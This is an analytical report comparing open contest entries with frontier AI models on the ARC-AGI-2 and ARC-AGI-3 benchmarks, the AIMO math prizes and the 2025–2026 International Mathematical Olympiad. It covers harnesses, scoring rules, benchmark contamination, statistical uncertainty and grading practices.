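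Both Qwen3.8 models reason at length before answering, which NVIDIA had said would not fit into the contest's time limit. With Qwen3.8-27B, Nguyen and Trinh had about 62,000 tokens for each test grid. To work within that limit, they capped the length of its reasoning, gave every grid one long attempt before starting any second attempts, and had the model write a program to check against the examples. These and other changes raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the original model with no time limit, at $0.45 a puzzle.

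Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token, so it runs fast but takes up a lot of memory. Nguyen and Trinh removed the parts it used least for ARC puzzles and programming, which freed memory for it to work on several puzzles at once.

The contest budget therefore limited NVARC's score, but it did not hold every team to that level. Teams in 2025 lacked small open-weight models that reasoned this well and some of the engineering needed to run them. In December 2025, ARC Prize had judged that reaching 85% was mainly an engineering problem, but that reaching it cheaply still required new scientific ideas. A year later, four teams reached 85% within the contest's limits. Nguyen and Trinh's results suggest that better open-weight models and careful engineering can explain much of that progress, though their best score was still well short of 85%.

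### Practice on ARC puzzles

Some of the commercial models' improvement may be specific to ARC. ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

*ARC Prize 2025* argues that this helps models even on hidden puzzles, though the organisers could not say how large the effect was or whether developers had intended it. The effect makes the rise from 18.3% to 95.8% weaker evidence of progress in general reasoning.

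Practice on ARC does much less to explain why commercial models overtook NVARC. NVARC had trained its model on 3.2 million ARC-style puzzles and then trained it again on each hidden puzzle's examples. If practice on ARC were enough, NVARC should have had the advantage. A leak of the semi-private puzzles could explain the result, since it would help only the commercial models, but ARC Prize did not report finding one.

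### How developers get a score without publishing

Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize chooses which commercial models to test for its Verified Leaderboard, and a commercial service must bring in more than $10 million a month to qualify. The reasoning is that a company with that many paying customers has to make its model useful for many things, and so has less reason to tune the model to one benchmark.

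The developer first agrees not to retain any data. ARC Prize then sends the semi-private puzzles to the model, which must answer without running code or searching the web. The score comes from a single run, which may cost up to $10,000. That is about $83 for each of the 120 puzzles, more than 400 times NVARC's cost per puzzle.

ARC Prize publishes the score but does not require the developer to release the model's parameters, its code or an account of how it works, as a contest team must to get a private-set score. The developer can therefore keep its methods secret and still get an independently tested result on puzzles of similar difficulty.

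Outside teams face stricter terms on the same leaderboard. They must publish everything they built and let ARC Prize inspect the code, and their semi-private score must be within three points of their public one. They may still use a closed model if anyone can buy access to it. Poetiq got a verified score this way, using an open-source harness with Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model. The same system could not have entered the Kaggle contest.

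Developers can also have a model tested before releasing it. ARC Prize then publishes the result within 30 days of the release, and a sponsor cannot delay it further. The policy sets no deadline for a model that is never released, so a developer could have an internal model tested without the public learning the score.

In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC scores in their model cards, the documents developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks.

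## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: contest agents and frontier models change places

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. In a trial contest the previous summer, simple search programs had completed more levels than any agent built on a language model. By September 2026, an OpenAI model was scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Frontier models now lead the contest entries, by a margin that depends heavily on the software around the models.

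### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, takes one action and sees what changes. Depending on the game, an action is one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. The player isn't told what the actions do or how to win. In the game ls20, for example, the player has to discover that it must carry a symbol across a map, that certain objects change the symbol, and that the symbol has to match another one at the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

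The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games are easier, and the designers made the hidden ones different so that practice on the public games would help less than it had on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished it on their first attempt. When the organisers say that humans can solve 100% of the games, they mean people as a group, and individuals do worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one public game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

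The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. For each level, ARC Prize divides the median first-time player's number of actions by the AI's number and squares the result. An AI that takes 20 actions on a level that people finish in 10 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%, according to ARC Prize's documentation. Later levels carry more weight. Here is a made-up game, shortened to five levels:

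| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | did not finish | 0% | 0 |

The total is 4.42 out of 15, so the AI scores 29% despite finishing four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

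At launch, the human standard was the second-best of ten players, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize switched to the median in April because one lucky run could set the standard for a level. It also began giving up to 115% for beating the human standard on a level, which can make up for a weaker score on another level of the same game. Together, the changes added about half a point to scores.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason at length, or write and run programs, without losing any points.

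### The 2025 preview contest

ARC Prize tried out the format in July and August 2025, with three public games for practice and three hidden ones for the ranking. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), 12 agents entered, and the organisers tested eight of them on the hidden games. They ranked the agents by levels completed, and search programs took the first four places.

| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Efficiency score |
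|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search guided by a small neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search using a map of past screens | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search using a map of past screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random search with some rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
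| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |

Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, an AI company in Zurich, built the winner, StochasticGoose. While it plays, a small neural network learns to predict which actions will change the picture, and the agent tries those more often. In one public game, the agent clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned which objects respond. It explores as much as it can and relies on reaching a winning position by chance, without trying to work out the goal.

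The third-placed agent did no learning at all. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how it works:

1. It divides each screen into single-coloured shapes and ignores anything that looks like a status bar.
2. It sorts the shapes into five groups by how much they look like buttons or objects, using their size, form and colour.
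3. It adds the screen to a map of every screen so far, which records where each action led.
4. It tries an untested action from the most promising group. If the current screen has none left, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that does.

This works because the games are deterministic, so the same action on the same screen always has the same result. Over five eight-hour runs, the agent completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. Sixteen of the completed levels were in the hidden games. In the official test, it completed only 12 hidden levels because a bug made it repeat actions that reset the game.

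Rudakov and colleagues also compared their graph search with Fluxonian, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 4,000 actions per game. The graph search completed 10 hidden levels, Fluxonian completed 5, and an agent that pressed buttons at random completed 6.

Ranking by levels completed favoured search, however, because the number of actions only broke ties. On the efficiency score, Fluxonian would have come second, with more than twice the graph search's score, because its language model wasted far fewer moves on the few levels it completed.

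### Whether the launch scores are comparable

When the full benchmark came out, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. StochasticGoose's 12.58% came from a very different test, so the gap between it and these scores doesn't mean much.

The games had changed between the preview and the full benchmark. ARC Prize concluded from the preview that random search could beat some of the games, and for the full benchmark it required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. At least two of the three hidden preview games later became part of the easier public set.

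The new rules also cut off long searches. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions for each level it completed, but the official tests of frontier models stop a model after five times the number of actions a human takes. Tim Scarfe, who interviewed the Tufa Labs team, describes StochasticGoose as a brute-force approach that collapsed once the organisers scored efficiency. It would probably have done badly on the 2026 games too.

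The contest agents did lead on the preview games. Frontier models without special software had scored 0% on them, according to Rudakov and colleagues. So a small program built for a task can beat a much more capable general model, but we can't tell from the preview who would have led on the full benchmark in March.

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that models often mistook a game for a familiar one, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and could not abandon that idea. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer on the project, guessed that only a completely new kind of system would master the benchmark, not a big lab using money and computing power, but a big lab's model mastered it within six months.

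### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize awarded its first milestone prize, worth $37,500, to the best open-source entries submitted by June 30. All three winners used open-weight language models, so the contest teams had moved away from the methods that won the preview.

Tufa Labs came first again with an agent called The Duck, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Its software turns the game state into Python variables, and the model writes and runs code to study them before it acts. The model can view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on one region. When the record of play grows too long, the software drops its oldest messages.

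The second- and third-placed agents, Reki and forge, both use Google's Gemma-4-31B. They show the model pictures of recent screens and prompt it for its next moves in a fixed format. Reki also has the model update a set of notes roughly every ten steps.

Elaborate software did not help much. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made The Duck worse, and that the gains came from better base models and the ability to use images. Forge included a system for generating several possible moves and choosing between them, but its best-scoring run had that system switched off. ARC Prize's announcement doesn't give the winners' scores, so we can't tell from it whether they were ahead of the frontier models in June.

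A second milestone followed on September 30, and ARC Prize released the final results on December 4. Faisal reported that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that Yi-Chia Chen, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

### Frontier scores by date

Frontier models improved very little until their scores began to rise in July. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

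ARC Prize tests these models with one of two harnesses, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. The table combines ARC Prize's scores with those in Faisal's report.

| Date | System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
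|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness but trails GPT-6.2 Astra with the Provider Adapter, so the choice of harness affects the models' ranking as well as their scores.

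On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's new Gemini 4 Argon both score below the contest winner, which reached 72.56% running offline on Kaggle's machines. The two-point lead over Astra could easily be luck, since the contest and the frontier tests use different sets of only 55 games each. The 23-point lead over Argon probably isn't.

But Tufa Labs could design the software around its model, while the standard harness is the same for every company. The Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison, and with it all three frontier models beat the contest winner by at least about 25 points.

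### Why the harness matters so much

OpenAI worked out in July why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so poorly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and short notes, so the model had to make sense of the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 screens.

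When OpenAI fixed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder also reports that the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features already in Anthropic's interface. If so, the same harness handicapped OpenAI's models more than Claude, and some of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in July came from the test setup.

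Other developers got much higher scores from the same models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program. Their software, Schema, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and the model plans its moves inside the program before making them in the game. This suits the scoring because planning uses no actions. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official harness.

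That figure is inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games in advance, and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them just by replaying human moves. Still, several teams have got similar results in similar ways. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists a self-reported 99.0% for an agent called baseline1, at a cost of $400. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Jean-François Puget, one of the two members of the team that won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, co-wrote the NVIDIA article.

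ARC Prize bases its case against custom harnesses on an experiment run before the launch. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on games the researchers had not seen. On a version of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such software mostly adds human insight about particular games, and that a truly general system wouldn't need it.

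This is a good reason to distrust scores on the public games, but it is a weak objection to the Provider Adapter. Keeping a model's reasoning and condensing its history gives the model no information about the games, and OpenAI does both in its ordinary products. The adapter also worked on hidden games. Kamradt's own rule was that anything behind a company's public interface counts as part of the model, provided the company didn't build it for ARC.

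The Duke design, which lets a model search its own history with code, proved useful beyond the model it was built for. The Duck works similarly with a much smaller model. Alexis Fox, the lead author of the Duke work, shared first place in the 2026 paper competition with co-authors for an approach of this kind.

### What reversed the order

The change in scoring removed much of the search programs' advantage, but frontier models rose mostly because the models themselves improved.

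Press coverage often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW had also made the mistake of comparing them. The harness still can't explain a large part of the improvement. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones, a gain of more than 60 points.

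The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning for GPT-6 Astra. With reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. At high effort, the run cost about $19,000 in the adapter and $41,000 in the standard harness, where the model scored 54.8%.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used it to plan, much as Schema makes a model do. The technical report predicted in April that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models. Some of the improvement could also come from training on similar games, and the published scores don't show how much.

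## OpenAI's o3 and the AIMO winners on the same 50 problems

In March 2025, the organisers of the AIMO Prize tested o3-preview, an early, unreleased version of OpenAI's o3, on 50 hidden problems from their own contest. The model solved 43 at its lowest computing setting. The two leading contest entries each solved 35, even on a much faster machine than the contest allowed. The model and the contest entries answered the same problems, whereas the ARC comparisons mostly set a contest score on one group of hidden puzzles against a frontier score on another.

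AIMO published the results that September in an article titled *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*, which also concluded that the gap was small after accounting for cost. One test cannot show that the gap is shrinking, and most of the scores are evidence against it being small.

### The second Progress Prize

The problems came from AIMO's second Progress Prize, which opened on Kaggle in October 2024 and drew more than 2,000 teams. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 110 problems: 10 published samples, 50 for the public leaderboard and 50 for the final ranking. Each notebook received the problems one at a time and had five hours on four L4 processors, or about six minutes a problem.

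In one sample problem, three airlines fly from an island every 100, 120 and 150 days respectively. The solver must find the longest run of days without a flight that is guaranteed whatever days the airlines start on. In the online discussion that Rute started, mathematicians noticed that a program could find the answer, 79, by trying every combination of schedules in about 7 million steps. AIMO had wanted problems that brute force could not solve, and most of the other samples do need some mathematical insight before a program is useful.

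The table gives the results of three teams whose scores on both sets are known.

| Team | Public leaderboard | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| NemoSkills | 33 | 34 |
| imagination-research | 34 | 31 |
| Yoshihara, Yamaguchi and Inoue | 29 | 28 |

NemoSkills, a team from NVIDIA, won. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports a first prize of $262,144, which the team directed to the company's charitable foundation. One member, Ivan Sorokin, later won the 2025 ARC contest as one of the two members of NVARC.

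Scores during the contest tended to jump when a company released a new open-weight model. The top score had been stuck at 10 for weeks when Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024. It then rose to 18, and to 20 a day later. It rose again from 25 to 27 soon after AIMO approved DeepSeek-R1. Rute thought the "usual R&D cycle of large labs" was raising scores more than any ideas specific to the contest.

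### How the two leading entries worked

The NVIDIA team collected 540,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums, where people discuss competition mathematics. It had two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write solutions to them. For the contest, the team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2.2 million of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, then trained it briefly on 15,000 solutions that used Python code for the hard calculations. The final model's parameters were a weighted average of those from before and after this second step.

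During the run, the system made a batch of attempts at each problem and took the most common answer. If the first four or five attempts to finish gave the same answer, it cancelled the rest and saved the time for harder problems. The team also stored the model's parameters in a more compact format and added a small model that predicted the next few tokens. Together, these two changes raised the speed from 210 to 554 tokens a second.

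imagination-research started from a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1. You, Ning and Lin (2025), in *Deepseek-14b-sft-dpo4*, describe training it further on worked solutions and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They give the released version's scores as 34 on the public leaderboard and 29 on the private one. AIMO lists the team at 31, which probably came from another submission.

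### The test of o3-preview

AIMO wrote the problems for the contest and had never put the hidden ones online. Teams learned only how many they had solved. Because o3-preview ran on OpenAI's own servers, AIMO gave it the 50 problems from the public leaderboard and withheld the 50 that decided the prizes, as ARC Prize does with closed models.

The low, medium and high settings gave o3-preview increasing amounts of computing for each problem. Outsiders do not know what hardware OpenAI used or how long the model ran at any of them. AIMO reported these scores:

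| System | Conditions | Solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| NemoSkills | Kaggle's four L4 chips | 33 |
| NemoSkills | Eight H100 chips | 35 |
| imagination-research | Kaggle's four L4 chips | 34 |
| imagination-research | Eight H100 chips | 35 |
| o3-preview | Low compute | 43 |
| o3-preview | Medium compute | 46 |
| o3-preview | High compute | 47 |
| o3-preview | High compute, counting second-ranked answers | 50 |
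| Five winning teams | Pooled | 38 |
| All teams, more than 2,000 | Pooled | 47 |

o3-preview's score of 50 includes three problems on which it ranked a wrong answer first and the right one second. An ARC contest entry may offer two answers, but an AIMO entry may offer only one, so 47 is the score to compare with the AIMO results.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) summarises the experiment as commercial models solving all 50 problems against 34 for the best open-source entry, a gap of 16. The gap is eight when o3-preview on its low setting and the contest entries on the faster machine each give one answer per problem. OpenAI also never sold o3-preview, so it was not a commercial model in the ordinary sense.

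### What a pooled score measures

A pooled score counts a problem as solved if any team in the pool got it right. All the teams together scored 47, the same as o3-preview at its high setting. This does not mean that contest entries could match the model, because a working system would need some way of knowing which of 2,000 teams had the right answer to each problem.

With that many teams, luck alone can produce a high pooled score. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If 2,000 teams guessed at random on every problem, the average team would solve 0.05 problems out of 50. But the chance that at least one team guessed a given problem correctly is 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86%, so the pooled score would be about 43.

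Real entries are not like this. Many teams ran copies of the same public notebooks, which tend to repeat the same wrong answers, and a team that solves 30 problems is plainly not guessing. The calculation shows only that a pool of entries can score very well even if no single entry does.

Pooling attempts also inflates the score of a single good model. Nitarach ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the third Progress Prize and averaged 39.3 out of 50 by taking a vote among eight attempts. The organisers estimated that the same model would solve about 45.5 of the private problems if one correct answer in 20 attempts were enough, and about 49 if it had 100 attempts. The figures are not exactly comparable because the leaderboard and private problems differ, but most of the rise must come from counting more attempts.

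The five winners' pooled score is more useful because it is the most they could have scored by combining their answers. Even a perfect judge, choosing the best of the five answers to every problem, would have got 38, five fewer than o3-preview solved at its low setting with one answer per problem. The larger pool of teams left three of the 50 problems unsolved, while o3-preview ranked the right answer first or second for all three.

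### Where the extra problems came from

AIMO's scores allow a rough breakdown of the 14 problems between NemoSkills on Kaggle and o3-preview at its high setting.

| Change | Score | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|
| NemoSkills moves from Kaggle's chips to eight H100s | 33 to 35 | 2 |
| o3-preview at low compute replaces NemoSkills | 35 to 43 | 8 |
| o3-preview moves from low to high compute | 43 to 47 | 4 |

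AIMO describes the middle step as seven problems, but its own scores show a difference of eight. If we start from imagination-research instead, the steps are one, eight and four problems.

Better hardware helped surprisingly little. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, compared with 96 for Kaggle's machine, and each chip is much faster. With the H100s, NemoSkills solved two more problems and imagination-research solved one more.

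This is partly because both teams had built their systems for the small machine. More hardware lets a 14-billion-parameter model make more attempts, but it doesn't make the model larger. More attempts also help little when the model keeps reaching the same wrong answer, because a majority vote will still pick that answer. Moshkov and colleagues tested their contest model on 256 problems from other competitions, with 16 attempts per problem. At least one attempt was right on 81.3% of the problems, but the vote selected the right answer on only 69.1%. On a 50-problem contest, that difference would be worth about six problems.

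The team had a partial remedy, GenSelect, which trained a model to read summaries of several solutions and choose the most convincing one. The winning entry didn't use it because of the contest's time limit. On the same 256 problems, the contest model scored about 68% by voting among 64 attempts, while the team's later 32-billion-parameter model scored about 77% with GenSelect. That improvement would equal roughly four problems in 50.

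The estimate may be too generous, because late in the contest the team had a model that did better on the team's own tests but could not get a higher score with it on Kaggle. Still, the estimate suggests that NemoSkills lost more than two problems to the contest's limits. The team might have done better by designing for better chips from the start than its finished entry did when run on them after the contest. Some of the eight problems in the middle step may therefore be due to the contest's rules rather than to an advantage only OpenAI had.

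The middle step also includes any difference in computing power. If o3-preview's low setting used far more than eight H100s, the extra hardware accounts for some of the eight-problem gap. If it used less, the gap between the systems themselves was larger than eight problems.

OpenAI's model also had trouble choosing between answers. It got four more problems right with high compute than with low, and would have got another three right if it had always chosen correctly between its first and second answers.

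### Whether the lead could be luck

Eight problems out of 50 is not a huge margin. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for how far luck typically moves a score. If a system solves a fraction p of n problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

For o3-preview's score of 43, p is 0.86 and the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. For NemoSkills' score of 35, p is 0.70 and the standard error is 6.5 points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 4.9² + 6.5², which is 8.1 points, or about four problems. The lead of eight problems is about two standard errors, which only just clears the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The plausible range for the true lead is from almost nothing to 16 problems.

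But both systems answered the same questions, so the runs were not independent. An unusually hard set of 50 would have lowered both scores without changing the difference between them much. Miller therefore recommends a paired test, which compares the systems problem by problem. Problems that both systems solved, or both missed, give no evidence about which is better, so the result depends on how many of the remaining problems each system solved.

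A paired test requires knowing which problems each system solved, and the totals don't show that. They do show that o3-preview solved exactly eight more of the disputed problems than NemoSkills did. The table below shows three of the possible splits. The last column gives the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if each disputed problem were a coin toss.

| Solved only by o3-preview | Solved only by NemoSkills | Lead in standard errors | Chance if equally good |
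|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.9% |
| 13 | 5 | 2.0 | 9.6% |

The bottom row is about what you would expect if the two systems' successes were unrelated. But models tend to fail on the same problems, so the truth is probably nearer the top two rows.

Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of one model's score. This gives a rough estimate of the standard error when problem-by-problem results are missing. Here the estimate is 4.9 to 6.5 points, so the lead is 2.5 to 3.3 standard errors, which also suggests that the lead was real.

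The other steps in the breakdown are much less certain. Nitarach submitted one unchanged system 21 times in the third contest and got scores from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. In the second contest, a notebook that had scored 10 could score 13 to 15 when resubmitted, according to a participant in Rute's discussion. The one or two problems that the contest entries gained from better hardware could easily be such variation. Even the four that o3-preview gained from extra computing could be partly luck.

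### Repeated submissions to the same problems

The contest entries had an advantage that o3-preview did not. Teams could submit once a day for over five months and see their score on the same 50 public problems each time, so a team could have made more than 150 attempts.

As in the ARC contest, a team's best score from many attempts is partly luck. In Nitarach's 21 identical runs, the highest score was almost three problems above the average. If AIMO took the Kaggle scores of 33 and 34 from the leaderboard, they may be a problem or two higher than a typical run of the same systems. A fresh run on H100s would not have been inflated in this way, so better hardware may have helped by more than the difference in scores.

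If the teams had also tuned their systems to these 50 problems, the benefit would carry over to the H100 runs. Then 35 would be too high as a measure of how the entries do on new problems, and the eight-problem gap would be too small.

The private scores suggest that neither effect was large. NemoSkills solved one more problem on the private set than on the public one. *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (Yoshihara, Yamaguchi and Inoue, 2025) reports a drop of one, and imagination-research dropped three. On average, the three teams lost one problem. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of the platform, found that public and private scores typically differ by 5% to 10%, which would be about two or three problems here.

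Moshkov and colleagues describe the daily submissions as more frustrating than helpful. With one attempt a day and so much variation between attempts, they found it hard to tell which changes had worked.

### Whether the gap was small, and shrinking

AIMO's argument that the gap is small depends on cost. ARC Prize valued 12 hours on the same kind of machine at $50, so AIMO's five-hour contest run would cost about $21, or 42 cents a problem. It would be unfair to expect a system on that budget to match one that might have cost a hundred times as much to run.

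Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much computing o3-preview used to score 43 out of 50 without knowing which chips it ran on and for how long. A retail price would not be enough either, because a company can charge more or less than its costs.

The scores give some reason to doubt that cost explains most of the gap. With eight H100s, the contest entries solved one or two more problems but were still eight behind. For computing power to account for those eight, o3-preview's low setting would have had to use far more than eight H100s, and the extra computing power would have had to help much more than it did in the cases AIMO measured. That is possible, since a better model may make better use of extra time, but then the model would also be part of the explanation.

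The eight-problem gap looks smaller when measured by problems solved than by problems failed. NemoSkills solved 81% as many problems as o3-preview, but it failed on more than twice as many (15, compared with seven). The second comparison is more informative for someone who wants to know whether an open system can handle the hardest problems in the set.

AIMO tested o3-preview on only one date, so the result can't show whether the gap was "shrinking". The top Kaggle score rose from 10 to 34 within a single contest, which shows how fast open systems were improving, but closed models were improving too. The test was also six months old when AIMO published the results, so it could not show how far apart open and closed models were in September.

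Later results show further progress by open models. Nitarach's average of 39.3 came from a freely available model with no extra training, and it beats the 35 that the 2025 winners scored on eight H100s. The problems were meant to be harder than those of the second contest, although the machine was more powerful. To find out whether the gap between open and closed models had narrowed, AIMO would also have needed to run a current closed model on the newer problems.

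## The International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and 2026

AIMO's grand prize is for reaching the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants write full proofs. Frontier developers have tried the IMO's problems directly. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold, with models not yet available to the public. A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported full marks, and an open-weight system from NVIDIA scored one point above the gold cutoff.

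IMO contestants solve six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points. About 8% of contestants win gold, and the score they need depends on how hard the problems are. The gold cutoff was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so a score of 30 can earn gold in one year and silver in another.

Volunteer mathematicians called coordinators decide the marks. They work from confidential marking schemes, hear from the leaders of the national teams and consult other coordinators, so that every student loses the same number of points for the same gap in a proof. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and was a coordinator in 2025, describes a cooperative effort to agree on a consistent score. At the 2024 olympiad, the coordinators settled even a couple of difficult cases without taking them to the final jury meeting.

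### Who took part in 2025

Four companies' results drew most of the attention.

| Developer | Result | Form of the proofs | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 35 points | Ordinary mathematical English | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI | 35 points | Ordinary mathematical English | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| Harmonic | Five of six problems | Formal | A computer |
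| ByteDance | 30 points | Formal | A computer and IMO graders |

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. This removes most of the need to trust a human marker, though someone still has to confirm that the formal problem matches the original. Google used formal proofs in 2024, when its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took two to three days. ByteDance's system also needed three days for its 30 points in 2025, and it proved a fifth problem only after the deadline.

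Google's 2025 system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English within the students' time limit. Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google gave the model extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and some general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. Students may practise on past solutions but can't bring them into the exam.

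OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that the company's experimental model had also worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Mowshowitz singles out OpenAI's claim that it had not built the model for the IMO as the most impressive part. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, the three former medallists marked the proofs blind and accepted a proof only if all three agreed.

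At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Harmonic all solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Five students got full marks, so the best students still outscored these systems.

### What the official grading covered

According to GDN Online, 2025 was the first year the IMO officially coordinated with AI developers. However, *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, written by a grader, reports that no formal agreement or regulation governed the AI systems' participation, and that nobody had specified what official certification would involve.

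The same grader saw company representatives at the closing party carrying laptops and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Marking proofs this way skips most of what makes IMO marks reliable, including the marking scheme and the discussion with other coordinators. Another grader's blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators for their opinion is very different from using channels the organisers have endorsed.

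Google's result has better support than this suggests. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed the 35 points and praised the proofs as clear and mostly easy to follow. Neither grader named the companies at the party, and Google may have gone through a fuller review. But the IMO had set no rules beforehand, so even with official marks, Google's run was not an official entry like a registered team's.

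Dolinar also warned that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google's announcement ends with a similar note. Suppose one company's model writes a single proof, and another's writes a thousand, from which an employee picks the best. The two proofs could be identical and deserve the same marks, so a grader could not tell that only the first company's model can solve the problem on its own.

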